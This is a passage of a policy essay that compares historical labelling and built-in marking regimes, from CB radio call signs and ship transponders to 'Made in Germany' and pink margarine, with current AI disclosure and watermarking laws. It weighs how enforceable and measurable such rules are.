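Trucks were easier for the FCC to check because they had to stop at weighing stations. It inspected radio-equipped trucks at some of these stations in California in early 1974 and ran a nationwide inspection programme that June. Nearly 57% of the operators in the CB-equipped trucks it inspected had no licence, and therefore no official call sign to announce.

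All this harmed law-abiding users. The auditors surveyed businesses whose CB licences were about to expire, and 31% did not intend to renew. Of those, 80% listed channels crowded with hobby talk as a reason. The auditors sent out 588 questionnaires, of which 91 were undeliverable and only 339 produced usable answers. The most annoyed businesses may have been more likely to reply.

### Small fines, and only for licence holders

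Congress gave the FCC power to fine CB operators in 1962. The fine was $100 for each rule broken, up to $500, but the FCC routinely cut the $100 to $25. Until 1970 it also generally spared first offenders. GAO gives the results for three fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Fines assessed | Fines paid | Amount assessed | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 610 | 360 | $124,000 | $28,366 |
| 1973 | 503 | 321 | $100,000 | $22,525 |
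| 1974 | 1,159 | 696 | $264,000 | $55,011 |
| Total | 2,272 | 1,377 | $488,000 | $105,902 |

Violators paid about 61% of the fines but only 22% of the total amount originally imposed. If the paid and unpaid fines were originally similar in size, about half of the shortfall came from the FCC reducing fines and half from people not paying. The FCC could refer unpaid fines to the Department of Justice, but generally didn't, because federal prosecutors were reluctant to pursue such small sums. It also couldn't begin to revoke a licence just because the holder had ignored a fine. The FCC stopped routinely reducing fines in June 1975.

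The FCC had stronger penalties. It revoked 282 CB licences from 1972 to 1974, and the Department of Justice prosecuted 29 truckers after operations in 1974. All 29 pleaded guilty or were found guilty. But prosecution was too slow and severe for ordinary cases, and 282 revocations were very few compared with a million licences.

The worst flaw was that the FCC could fine only licence holders. An unlicensed operator who broke the same rule usually received a warning letter. In fiscal 1974 the FCC identified about 3,400 unlicensed operators, about 2,200 of whom were truckers. Getting a licence therefore made a person easier to trace and punish. The British law of 1903 had the opposite effect, because police could arrest a dangerous driver on the spot if the car had no number plate.

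The FCC asked Congress to correct this. A bill printed in the U.S. Senate's *Communications Act Amendments* (1976) would have let the FCC fine anyone, licensed or not, up to $2,000 for each offence. It would have capped the total in any one notice at $5,000 for an ordinary user and $20,000 for a broadcaster. Congress extended the fines to unlicensed operators in 1978, after CB radio had become a national craze.

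### What the citation counts miss

The 2,398 citations, about one for every 460 licences, understate how many CB operators broke the rules, because they cover only the violators whom engineers managed to find. Operators who never gave a call sign were among the hardest to find. The FCC called the violations rampant and received 31,000 complaints about them in fiscal 1975.

The counts also rise and fall with enforcement effort. The number of fines more than doubled between 1973 and 1974, while the FCC was setting up its travelling teams. The teams alone could explain much of the increase, though operators may have been behaving worse. The FCC had told Congress in 1970 that more mobile monitoring would produce a proportionate rise in detected violations.

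Even the ranking of offences is uncertain. An engineer can hear a missing call sign in any conversation but has to visit a station to measure its antenna, so the 25% partly reflects how easy the offence was to notice. The figures also omit operators who successfully hid their identity, which would make the true share higher. Nobody knows which of these opposing errors was larger.

The 57% figure for truckers is better in one respect, because the inspectors counted both licensed and unlicensed drivers. But it can't be generalized to all CB users, because truckers had more reason than most to stay off the register and the FCC did not choose the trucks at random. GAO found no reliable count of unlicensed operators for CB as a whole. The FCC thought about a third of serious violators were unlicensed, and other estimates ranged from 50% to 80% of all violators.

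The FCC's measurements of its own success were also weak. It compared violations before and after each team's visit to a city, but often did the second round of listening on a Sunday evening, when people might use CB differently.

The first enforcement figures under the new AI laws will be hard to interpret for the same reason. Few penalties for unlabelled deepfakes could mean that people are labelling them or that inspectors can't find the unlabelled ones. Checking a random sample would be much more informative than counting fines.

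### How the CB licence ended

The FCC was struggling to maintain the register long before giving it up. In *C B Radio*, Quello (1976), then an FCC commissioner, wrote that about 600,000 applications were arriving each month. The FCC had begun to let buyers transmit as soon as they had posted the form, because the long wait for a licence encouraged them to start illegally. The post office had returned between 5,000 and 6,000 paid-for licences, many because the applicant had moved or given a wrong address. Even if one of those operators gave the correct call sign, an inspector who heard it would have had trouble finding him.

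The FCC also tried making the rules easier to follow. From September 1975, an operator who started a conversation no longer had to announce the other station's call sign, only his own. The FCC dropped its express ban on chitchat at the same time. To help users understand and obey the rules, it announced a further set in the Federal Register (1978).

In 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to authorise CB use without individual licences, and in 1983 the FCC ended them. The FCC's *Review of Personal Radio Services Rules* (2010) explains that the agency had authorised most personal radio use by rule, with no separate licence for each device, because of "the very large number of wireless devices". This reason is administrative and does not mention missing call signs. The number of applications would probably have strained the system even if every operator had obeyed the rules. But both problems came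 from the number of users, which made licences slow to issue and violators slow to find.

Almost anyone of any age can now use CB radio, and the FCC expressly permits an on-air "handle" of the user's choice, so a name like "Silver Fox" is now legal. The radio must still be an FCC-certified model, and users may not raise its power. The FCC therefore exercises much of its remaining control through manufacturers, who are far easier to find than the people who buy their radios.

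### Transmitters that identify themselves

In February 1975, before it abolished the licence, the FCC began studying a rule that would require transmitters to carry an automatic transmitter identification system (ATIS). The radio would send a code whenever somebody used it, and engineers could read the code without waiting for the operator to give a call sign. Lipoff (1977) argued in *Transmitter Identifier Systems for CB Radio* that ATIS would help with both compliance and interference to television. The same equipment could also let users call a particular radio, which would have given them a reason to want it.

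The FCC liked the idea but saw several difficulties, which it set out in its reply to the GAO auditors:

- A code identifies a transmitter, so somebody would have to register who owned each one and update the register whenever a user sold it.
- The proposal did not require owners to modify the millions of radios already in use, many of whose makers had gone out of business. It would take six to eight years for most radios to have the system.
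- Some users would alter their radios to defeat it, and engineers would have to track them down by other means.

Cost was also a concern during a recession. CB radios never had to carry ATIS. The case for requiring it became even weaker after 1983, because there was no register of CB users to match a code against.

The idea did succeed for satellite video uplinks, which are ground stations that send signals up to a satellite, such as a news van covering a story. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic Transmitter Identification System (ATIS)* required every such uplink in the United States to have an ATIS encoder from 1 March 1991. In new transmitters, the encoder had to be built in so that it "cannot easily be defeated". When the FCC proposed updating the rule in 2012, *FCC Eyes Video Uplink ATIS Rule Changes*, an article in the trade magazine TV Technology, reported that each unit would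 need a ten-digit serial number that its operator could not change.

The FCC's purpose was to help satellite operators quickly identify the source of interference. An uplink that transmits on the wrong frequency or points at the wrong satellite can disrupt someone else's broadcast. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, reported in *An automatic transmitter identification system (ATIS) for analogue-modulation transmissions* (1994) that this interference was most often due to operator error and was difficult to trace quickly.

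Satellite uplinks lacked most of the features that made CB hard to police. Their operators were mostly professionals with expensive equipment. A crew that had made a mistake had little reason to hide and would probably welcome a phone call about it. The satellite company, which read the code, wanted the interference to stop and did not have to wait for a government van to find the source.

The FCC revised the requirement for digital video in 2013, and in 2017 it granted relief to many small businesses that faced unexpected costs to replace old equipment, according to its summary of *Implementation of Section 25.281(b) Transmitter Identification Requirements for Video Uplink Transmissions*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transmitter identification requirements for video uplink transmissions*, equipment made before August 2017 is now exempt if a software upgrade cannot make it comply.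 The requirement has lasted more than three decades, which suggests that it is workable but does not show how many uplinks comply.

The hidden marks that the EU, California and China now require on AI-generated content work on the same principle as ATIS, in that the maker builds the mark into the system so the user does not have to remember it. The FCC's objections to ATIS also apply to these marks. No one can oblige the maker of an AI model to add a mark to a copy that somebody has already downloaded, just as no one could oblige a bankrupt manufacturer to add one to its CB radios. Some users will remove the mark from newer models. There is also no register linking the marks to users, a gap the FCC foresaw in ATIS.

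### Which group chatbot operators resemble

The large companies that offer chatbots are much more like broadcasters than CB users. There are few of them, the authorities know where to find them, and they have valuable businesses to protect. An inspector can open a chatbot and see whether it discloses that it is a machine. Regulators who check can therefore reasonably expect high compliance from these companies.

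The comparison is weaker on incentives. The EU and American disclosure rules do not require chatbot providers to have a licence, so regulators cannot revoke one and must rely mainly on fines. A broadcaster gains from repeating its name, whereas a company that sells artificial companions may gain more when customers forget they are talking to software, so it has some reason to make the notice easy to overlook.

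People who run undisclosed bots under false names on social media resemble the CB operators. They are numerous and hard to trace, and not disclosing protects them. They are harder to detect than Mule Skinner, because any listener could notice a missing call sign, while an undisclosed bot may pass for a person. California's 2019 law targets this group. It does not regulate the platforms, but they hold account records and could serve as a control point, as the weighing stations did for truckers.

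The same AI model can serve both groups. A provider can make its chatbot announce itself, but the announcement is lost when a user copies the chatbot's answers into an account with a human name and photograph. Someone who runs a downloaded model does not need the provider's service.

Ordinary businesses with a chatbot on their website are almost as easy for an inspector to find as broadcasters, because they want customers to find them. But there may be far more of them, too many to check one by one. The EU avoids part of this problem by requiring the provider to design the disclosure into the system. California's new customer-service law avoids it by covering only very large businesses. Maine puts the duty on businesses of every size, so it may have too many to check.

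## Engineering reviews and field counts of marks built into products

As with satellite uplinks, governments have tried requiring built-in marks in plastic explosives, pistols, ships and drones. These four laws are the closest historical parallel to watermarking. Engineering reviews assess whether such a mark can work at all, while a field count shows how many of the products in use carry it. The count is usually more useful but harder to get, because someone has to find the unmarked products first.

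### Plastic explosives and tracer particles

In December 1988 a bomb containing plastic explosive destroyed Pan American flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. Plastic explosive gives off so little vapour that dogs and detectors have trouble finding it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, took up the problem, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' 2010 profile of the resulting treaty. Under the *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), manufacturers mix in a chemical that evaporates more easily. Dogs and commercially available detectors can then pick it up, according to LegaCarta, a database of trade treaties. The chemical works as a description label, because an airport screener can use it to detect plastic explosive in a suitcase but not to identify who made or bought it.

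States that join the treaty must ban the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosive and prevent its movement. The treaty could not take effect until 35 states, including at least five producers, had joined. It came into force on 21 June 1998 and had 143 parties by April 2010.

The drafters also gave states three years to use up, destroy or mark existing unmarked explosive in private hands, and fifteen years for most of what their armies and police held. An amendment in force since December 2005 raised the minimum amount of one marker from 0.1% to 1% of the explosive's mass. Governments made this change without negotiating a new treaty, which is encouraging for the EU's attempt to tie its watermarking standard to the state of the art. It is hard to say how much unmarked plastic explosive remains, since anyone who holds it illegally will not report it.

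Officials, manufacturers and gun owners in the United States have argued for decades about another additive, tracer particles called taggants. Each particle carries an identifying code that investigators can recover after an explosion and trace through sales records towards a buyer. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) that taggants would help against most bombers, though perhaps not the most sophisticated. It also reported a safety problem, because tests suggested that the particles made one smokeless powder and one booster explosive less stable.

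Congress returned to the question in 1996 and ordered a study, which was carried out by the National Research Council, a body that advises the US government on science. The law excluded black and smokeless powders from the study, although the council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) notes that these were "among the explosives used most often for illegal purposes". Sport shooters load them into ammunition, and gun owners' groups had fought tagging. Congress later changed its mind about studying the powders, and the council's interim report, *Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive Materials*, mentions a separate panel on them. That panel advised against requiring taggants in the powders for the time being.

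The main committee thought it technically feasible to tag some explosives but wanted more research to find a taggant that met its criteria. Its most important finding was that any marking scheme is flawed if it doesn't also provide for detecting unmarked explosives, because terrorists could get them from noncommercial sources (according to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings*). It recommended national investment in detecting them. The committee did not study plastic explosives, so it was not judging the 1991 treaty, but its objection applies equally to that treaty.

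The treaty probably succeeded where tagging stalled because it required less. Few factories make plastic explosive, and airports already had dogs and detectors. Tagging would have covered the ordinary blasting explosives that mines and quarries buy in bulk, and someone would have had to keep records linking each code to its buyers.

### Microstamping in California

Under California's microstamping law, an engraved firing pin stamps microscopic characters onto the cartridge case each time a pistol fires. The original law required these characters to give the pistol's make, model and serial number, so police who found a case at a crime scene could identify the pistol without having it and look for its buyer in sales records.

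Dealers in California may sell a new handgun only if it appears on a state list called the roster. In 2007 the legislature made microstamping a condition for adding new semiautomatic pistols, but the rule could not take effect until the state's Department of Justice certified that patents did not restrict the technology to a single manufacturer. The department did so on 17 May 2013, but later conceded that it had not confirmed that the technology itself was available.

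California approved no new semiautomatic pistol for almost ten years afterwards. Witnesses told a federal court that no commercial manufacturer had ever produced a handgun with the feature. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023) counted 832 handguns on the roster that March. All of them were listed because they had been on sale before the latest requirements, and the legislature would have classed them as unsafe if they were new.

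An earlier rule had also kept new pistols off the state's roster. Since 2007 they had needed two safety features against accidental firing, and only 32 pistols with both had been added. The number of distinct designs was even smaller, because the state counts the same gun in another colour as a separate model. But all 32 were added before microstamping took effect, so the new rule stopped even these few additions.

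Old models also left the roster. *New law sets gun control to autopilot in California* (2020), a CalMatters opinion piece opposing the law, gives 953 pistols on the roster in May 2013, 867 in January 2014 and 496 in October 2020, a fall of 48% since May 2013. (The court's figure of 832 is higher because it also includes other handguns.) Manufacturers have to pay an annual fee to keep a model listed and would have dropped some old models anyway, but without the freeze, newer ones could have replaced them.

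The industry and gun-control advocates disagree about whether manufacturers were unable or unwilling to comply. The industry's trade association sued, calling the requirement impossible. Smoking Gun's *California Finds Microstamping Viable*, written from the gun-control side, blames the industry for refusing to adopt it. In 2018 the California Supreme Court declined to settle the question, holding that courts cannot add an exception for impossibility to a law already passed, Courthouse News reported. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement in *Pena v. Lindley* (2018), in an opinion by Judge McKeown. One judge dissented because the state's test seemed too demanding for any manufacturer to pass.

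The federal judge who blocked the rule in March 2023 found that microstamping on a broad scale was neither technologically feasible nor commercially practical. In July 2025 California's Department of Justice, which was defending a policy its own state had adopted, reported that engraved firing pins can imprint a unique mark on a spent case. Both findings could be right, since a pin that works in a test may still be too expensive or unreliable for mass production. The lack of microstamped guns on the market does not settle whether the technology is practical, because manufacturers had little reason to try it. They could go on selling their old models in California, and sales to police were exempt.

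A law signed in September 2023 removed microstamping from the roster test and put a conditional duty on dealers instead, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*. From 1 January 2028, any semiautomatic pistol dealers sell must be able to microstamp if it was made or reached them on or after that date. A dealer or gunsmith may fit the component, so the rule no longer depends entirely on gun manufacturers. But it will take effect only if the department also finds that the components, or pistols with them, are commercially available, a decision due by July 2027.

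The department was also supposed to fund at least one licensed maker of components by 1 July 2026. A month after that deadline, Edwards (2026), writing for a gun-rights website in *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes*, had seen no announcement of the funding. Edwards thinks that missing the deadline, if the department did miss it, probably does not cancel the law, because the statute sets no penalty. But a 2028 start looks doubtful if nobody is making the parts.

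New pistols are reaching shops in California. On 3 September 2026 the state added 25 to its roster, two of them the same gun in different colours. CRPA's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026) credits the 2023 injunction for the additions and warns that the roster would freeze again without it. CRPA is a gun-rights group and a plaintiff in the case, and it is asking for donations. It seems to overstate the danger from microstamping, because the 2023 law had already removed that requirement from the roster test.

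### Ships that broadcast their position

Large ships carry a transmitter called an automatic identification system, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. Crews use the signals to avoid collisions, and ports and coastal authorities use them to follow traffic. Satellites can also receive the signals. The main international treaty on safety at sea requires the equipment on passenger ships, on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage that sail internationally, and on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage that sail only domestically. Warships are exempt, and each government decides how far the rule applies to its fishing fleet. The EU requires the equipment on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres, but many countries require less.

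This mark has an unusually good field count because ships that don't broadcast still show up on radar. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo and colleagues, 2024) compared vessels found in satellite radar images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with the broadcast positions. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, nor did 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity.

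The radar images cannot show which vessels had a duty to broadcast and ignored it, so these figures are not rates of lawbreaking. Many of the fishing vessels were off South Asia, South-East Asia and Africa, and their governments may not have required them to broadcast. Others report their positions privately to a fisheries authority, and some have a transmitter whose signal no receiver picked up.

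Welch and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring evasion in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*. They studied fishing vessels that normally broadcast and looked for gaps in their signals that poor reception did not explain. Suspected deliberate switching-off hid up to 6% of these vessels' activity. This is not quite a rate of violation, because a captain may lawfully switch off if broadcasting would endanger the ship, for instance near pirates, and because the figure excludes vessels that should have a transmitter but have never used one. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the untracked fishing fleet was never in the public system, and that switching-off explains a much smaller part of the gap.

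The transport fleet has better coverage, as one would expect from the rule. Merchant ships are large, so more of them must broadcast, and they have to call at ports where inspectors can check the equipment. Their crews also benefit directly when other ships can see them.

### Remote ID on drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls its Remote ID system a "digital license plate" for drones. The drone broadcasts an identifier and its position by radio, usually Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It also broadcasts the location of the operator's controls or, with some equipment, the take-off point. People nearby can receive the signal on a suitable phone. Operators can comply by flying a drone with the system built in or attaching a broadcast module. They can also fly without either at FAA-approved sites, such as some model aircraft fields. The rule exempts drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or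 less flown only for recreation.

The FAA issued the rule in January 2021. Most operators had to comply from 16 September 2023, and those who could not were given until 16 March 2024 to equip their drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*.

It is unclear how many drones comply with Remote ID. The main official review, GAO's *Drones* (2024), examined how police could use Remote ID and whether it could support advanced operations such as traffic management, but did not set out to measure compliance. The FAA put the fleet at about 727,000 commercial and 1.69 million recreational drones at the end of 2022, but it based these figures on registrations, and an owner who ignores Remote ID may well have ignored registration too. Researchers could get a better count with a method like the one used at sea. They could detect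 drones over a city by radar or camera and see what share were broadcasting, excluding those too light for the rule.

GAO's findings about the police who would read Remote ID signals are clearer. The agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation, and organisations representing the police said the FAA had not told them how. GAO interviewed only 23 police and drone industry groups and warns that they do not represent the whole country. But the FAA accepted GAO's recommendation to produce better guidance, which it is unlikely to have done if the police were well informed.

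GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety* adds that some police forces may not have the technology to receive the signal. Officers who do receive it get an identifier without a name. The names are in the FAA's registration database, which is generally closed to the public for privacy reasons. The FAA was building a connection to let police look up owners, and the Department of Homeland Security was developing an app to use it. In June 2024 neither agency had a plan or timeline for finishing. Local authorities still could not search the database themselves when people reported mystery drones over the north-eastern states later that year, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*.

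The FAA originally proposed a second channel that would send each drone's details over the internet, so that a reader would not need to be near the drone. It dropped this from the final rule because of practical difficulties it had not foreseen. Drone companies told GAO that the short-range broadcast could not provide the live, networked data that traffic management needs. An industry group also reported little willingness to build a network version alongside the broadcast.

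The FAA made the plate compulsory before it gave the police a way to look up the owner. In Britain in 1904, a constable could read a number plate without any equipment, and the county council that issued the number had a record of the owner.

### Three conditions, applied to downloadable AI models

Marks built into products seem to work best when few manufacturers make the product, the people who need the mark can read it, and few old or foreign products remain outside the rule. None of the four laws fully meets all three conditions.

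| Product | Makers | Readers | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic explosives | Few | Dogs and detectors already in use | Homemade explosives; old stock during the phase-out; producers in states outside the treaty |
| Pistols in California | Few, but none adopted the mark | Police examiners, with no marked cases to read | Models already on the roster; police guns; private sales |
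| Ships | Few makers of transmitters; many shipowners | Other crews, ports, coastal authorities and satellites | Warships; small vessels; many fishing fleets |
| Drones | A few large firms and many hobby builders | People nearby with a phone, but owners' names only through the FAA | Light recreational drones; approved flying sites |

An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can mark everything the model produces. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone can then download and alter them.

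Training a powerful model from scratch is expensive, so relatively few organisations do it. If they were the only makers, marking downloadable models would be much like marking plastic explosive. But anyone who changes a downloaded model and publishes the result is also a maker, and there are far more of these people. Marking could plausibly be enforced through the websites that offer models for download. California's coming ban on knowingly offering a model that does not mark its output should help with popular models on well-known sites. But the word "knowingly" gives site operators a reason not to test the models they host, and the ban doesn't cover copies that people send directly to each other.

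Having few manufacturers is not enough to make a marking law work if they can profitably refuse to comply, as they could with microstamping. Gun companies could keep selling old models as long as they paid the annual fee. The EU's grace period for existing AI generators lasted only four months, so AI providers can't rely on their old products as the gun companies did.

Tools for reading marks are less of a problem for AI content than they were for drones, because software can check a file anywhere. In California, large platforms must start looking for provenance data only five months after the duty to mark begins, a short delay compared with Remote ID's. No software can find a mark that a modified model never added, and how reliably it can read the marks that are present is a separate technical question.

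Old and foreign stock is the most serious difficulty. Explosives get used up and pistols eventually wear out, but a model file does neither, and copying it costs almost nothing. The plastic explosives treaty could give armies fifteen years to clear their stores because somebody was in charge of each store, whereas nobody is in charge of the copies of a model on private computers in dozens of countries. Although the EU rules bind foreign providers too, a regulator would struggle to fine a developer who is anonymous or has no business in the EU.

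Users will abandon many old models as better ones appear, and if the new ones carry marks, the unmarked share of AI content may fall without any enforcement. This helps less against deception, because an old model that produces convincing fake photographs will still produce them in ten years, and a person who wants to deceive does not need the newest one. By contrast, the treaty on plastic explosives could make some attacks harder even though it did not cover other explosives, because an unmarked homemade substitute could not do everything a bomber might want.

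The National Research Council's warning about unmarked explosives applies even more strongly to AI content. A photograph without a watermark is not necessarily genuine, just as a suitcase without a marker is not necessarily safe. Marks will usefully identify much of the ordinary AI content from large providers, but they are much weaker evidence about content that someone has worked to disguise.

A field count of marked AI content would also be harder than the count of ships, because no tool reliably detects AI images the way radar detects ships. Researchers could instead start by downloading the most popular models, generating images with each and recording what share carry a readable mark, weighted by the number of downloads. They would need to separate models that the law exempts from those that break it. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake of assuming that every fishing boat that isn't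 broadcasting is breaking the law.

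## Market evidence on labels of origin and content

Unlike field counts, trade figures and surveys can show how buyers and sellers responded to a label. They describe real shops and ports, but prices, tastes and rival products usually change in the same years, which makes the label's effect hard to isolate.

All the marks in this evidence are description labels. Some people campaigned for them to inform the public, others to turn the public against a competitor, and many for both reasons.

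### "Made in Germany"

In the 1880s British manufacturers complained that German firms were selling inferior goods as British. Sheffield's cutlers complained most, and their trade body helped the government draft the Merchandise Marks Act 1887. *‘Hidden’ British Protectionism* (Harvey, 2021), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examines the act's politics and its effect on trade.

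The act banned false descriptions of goods, including false indications of where they came from. Offenders faced a substantial fine or up to two years' hard labour, and customs officers could seize the goods at the port. The act did not require labels of origin, although DW's *'Made in Germany'* (2012) repeats the popular story that it made every trading nation label its goods with their country of origin. A foreign manufacturer could send goods to Britain with no writing on them, and customs would let them through.

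British customs officers interpreted the rule broadly. If goods from a country that did not speak English had English words on them, the label also had to show where they came from. Officers would stop a roll of cloth marked "Superfine black silk, 36 yards" if it lacked a place of origin. A senior customs official admitted that most of the goods detained in 1888 and 1889 were not fraudulent and merely had English on them. German goods made up less than a tenth of British imports but nearly half of the stoppages in the first full year. The rule remained hard to apply. Hansard records that in July 1900 the government was still preparing to ask its lawyers whether a decorated tin with English wording needed a mark of origin.

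Some merchants exploited the gap by importing blank goods and adding misleading marks after customs had passed them. Howard Vincent, a protectionist MP, wanted to stamp every import "made abroad", but a parliamentary committee rejected the idea in 1890. An act of 1926 made marks compulsory, but only for particular classes of goods.

Harvey concludes that the act was at least partly protectionist, and Vincent thought it existed mainly to protect English trade. But many free traders supported it as a measure against fraud. Its chief architect at the Board of Trade said it was meant to save buyers from deception and to protect tradesmen with a good name.

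Early evidence suggests that the label became a recommendation. A Glasgow textile importer told the 1890 committee that German manufacturers liked the act and put their names on goods whenever they could. That year, the British consul general in Berlin reported that buyers frequently asked for goods marked "made in Germany". The journalist Ernest Williams made the point famous in an 1896 book that called the act "a free advertisement for German manufactures". But he blamed Britain's industrial troubles mainly on foreign tariffs, transport subsidies and better technical education abroad, and noted that the London merchants who attacked the act had no data.

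The merchants also had a financial interest in their testimony. They earned commissions on German goods, and their customers could learn from a mark of origin where to buy direct. Their case wasn't entirely consistent, since Kenric Murray of the London Chamber of Commerce doubted that any purchaser "cares one iota what the nationality of goods is".

Harvey's monthly figures show that imports of manufactured goods dipped in 1888 but did not fall for long. Harvey also compared British imports from 11 countries between 1875 and 1900, allowing for prices and other influences on trade. Customs stopped goods from Germany and Belgium unusually often, yet imports from both countries were if anything higher than expected in the years after the act. Imports were also higher than expected in five of the six product groups tested, but the increase was statistically significant only for wine. These results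 are fairly good evidence that the act failed to keep German goods out, and weak evidence that the label helped to sell them.

The change in India was much larger. Germany's share of Indian imports rose from about 0.3% in 1888 to 2.5% in 1890. Harvey estimates that the act increased German and Belgian exports sixfold, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 68% to 2,045%. Harvey thinks it is probably too high, because German trade with Asia was growing anyway. The label's appeal to buyers was probably not the main cause of the increase. British customs also inspected foreign goods that were only passing through British ports, which gave German exporters a reason to ship directly. The share of German exports that travelled through Britain fell from 16% to 6% by 1895. If Indian officials had been recording some of those goods as British, part of the apparent rise in German imports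 came only from recording their origin correctly.

"Made in Germany" became a selling point, but the evidence that this happened within a few years of 1887 is mostly anecdotal. Whatever the timing, the general lesson for AI is that buyers decide what a label means after trying the products that carry it, even when legislators choose the words. Once most content involves some AI, "AI-generated" may put off very few people, in which case a law that relies on the label to deter them will stop working.

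Design agencies could object to AI labels for much the same reason as the merchants. An agency that labels its pictures as AI-generated lets its clients know that they could have used the generator themselves. Agencies will therefore have a reason to resist the label even if the public doesn't mind AI pictures.

### Import marks and "Made in USA"

The United States went further than Britain and required the mark itself. American origin labelling dates from the McKinley Tariff Act of 1890, according to Diaz Trade Law's *FTC Cracks Down on False Made in the USA Claims*. Under the current rule, imported goods must generally show their country of origin in English, and customs can hold an unmarked shipment until the importer marks it. (The origin rules for meat are better known for a court case about whether the government could compel them.)

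Customs officers can enforce this rule at the port because they already know that a crate from abroad contains foreign goods, so they can tell when a mark is missing. Once AI-generated content has left the provider's own service, there is no similar checkpoint where inspectors already know its origin.

The "Made in USA" label is voluntary for most American goods. Sellers use it because they think it attracts buyers, so regulators look for false labels instead of missing ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, allows an unqualified claim only if "all or virtually all" of the product was made in the United States. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Launches Made in the USA Enforcement Sweep* (2026) notes that Customs uses a different test of origin. Customs looks at where the product last underwent a substantial transformation. A product assembled in the United States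 from foreign parts may therefore need no foreign mark and still not qualify as "Made in USA".

Many of the recent cases fall into this gap. In April 2026 the FTC announced settlements with three sellers:

- TouchTunes agreed to pay $625,000 over electronic dartboards that it assembled in the United States with imported chips, cameras and screens. This was the largest sum so far under the FTC's 2021 labelling rule.
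- Americana Liberty and a related company agreed to pay $167,743 over American flags and display products, some of which came entirely from China.
- Oak Street agreed to pay $75,000 over shoes with uppers from the Dominican Republic and soles from Brazil.

In November 2026 the FTC brought a case against Elk River, a maker of safety harnesses, alleging that the company assembled them in Alabama from mostly foreign parts and materials (Nordqvist, *FTC harness case shows what companies need to substantiate*, 2026). The proposed judgment was $4.4 million (San Bernardino American News, *FTC Hits Elk River With $4.4M Over Made in USA Claims*, 2026). But the company could not afford that amount and would have to pay only $72,527, less than 2% of it, unless it had misrepresented its finances (AiSeek, *FTC proposes $4.4 million judgment over Elk River’s U.S.-origin claims*, 2026).

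A label can also become false when production changes and the label doesn't. One maker of measuring cups had long advertised its American production. When it could not meet demand in early 2021, it moved some production to China but kept the label. It later paid a penalty of $129,416, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Finalized for Falsely Labeling Goods as Made in USA*.

Like the citations for missing call signs, these cases cannot be used to estimate how common the offence is. The FTC resolved only four in 2024, according to the National Law Review. But they show where disputes arise when a product has mixed origins and the label allows only two options.

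If most content comes to involve some AI, "made by a human" will be the valuable claim, and people will be tempted to make it falsely. An "all or virtually all" test would exclude a novelist who asked a chatbot for plot ideas, and perhaps a photographer whose phone sharpened the picture. A looser test would let in work that most readers would call machine-made. American sellers can avoid the same problem by making a qualified claim, such as "assembled in USA with imported parts", and content labels could likewise say what the AI did. AI use would be harder to prove than foreign parts, though. A dartboard company has invoices for its foreign screens, but a writer who used a chatbot may have no record that an investigator could find.

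An executive order of March 2026 told the FTC to consider requiring online marketplaces to verify origin claims, according to McGuireWoods' *As FTC Increases Enforcement of Made in USA Claims*. A marketplace can at least ask a seller for supply records, whereas a social media platform checking AI disclosures would have little beyond the user's word and any provenance data in the file.

### Pink margarine

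Margarine, known in nineteenth-century America as oleomargarine, was a cheap butter substitute made from animal fats. Dairy farmers wanted protection from it, and shoppers had an interest in knowing which they were buying. A federal act of August 1886 taxed margarine, charged its makers and dealers for licences and required labelled packages. The act may have helped margarine in one respect. In *Schollenberger v. Pennsylvania* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the act as proof that Congress considered margarine a lawful article of commerce, and ruled that a state could regulate margarine from another state but could not exclude it.

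New Hampshire tried to ban margarine indirectly. Its law, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in full in *Collins v. New Hampshire*, required a word such as "Oleomargarine" on every package in plain letters at least half an inch high. A shopkeeper who sold a smaller amount had to give the buyer a similar label. The law also required any substitute for butter to be pink.

Collins, the local agent of the Chicago meat company Swift, sold a ten-pound package of margarine in Manchester, New Hampshire. The package was correctly labelled, but the margarine was the colour of butter instead of the pink the state required, and a court fined him $100. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in May 1898, with two judges dissenting. It held that no one would buy pink margarine at any price, so the rule amounted to a ban. If a state could demand pink, the court added, it could equally demand blue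 or black, or an offensive smell. The court cited no sales figures, but its prediction about shoppers was probably right.

The ruling rested on Congress's power over trade between states and did not affect the written label. The case helps distinguish informing buyers from disfiguring a rival's product. Buyers could already read what was in Collins's package, so the pink dye added almost no information, and it spoiled the food.

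The best argument for dyeing margarine pink is that the colour stayed with the food. A diner in a boarding house never saw the package, so a dishonest cook could serve margarine as butter. Diners would have recognised pink margarine on the plate, even without a label. Designers of hidden watermarks want the same durability without spoiling the picture, but they give up the dye's advantage of being visible to anyone.

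A visible AI label can inform people without spoiling what it labels, as a short caption under a picture does. A banner across the middle would inform them no better and would make the picture useless for most purposes. A compulsory robotic voice for telephone bots is harder to judge, because a caller cannot see a caption and might miss a spoken notice at the start. The EU's lighter rule for artistic deepfakes suggests that its legislators saw that a label could spoil a work.

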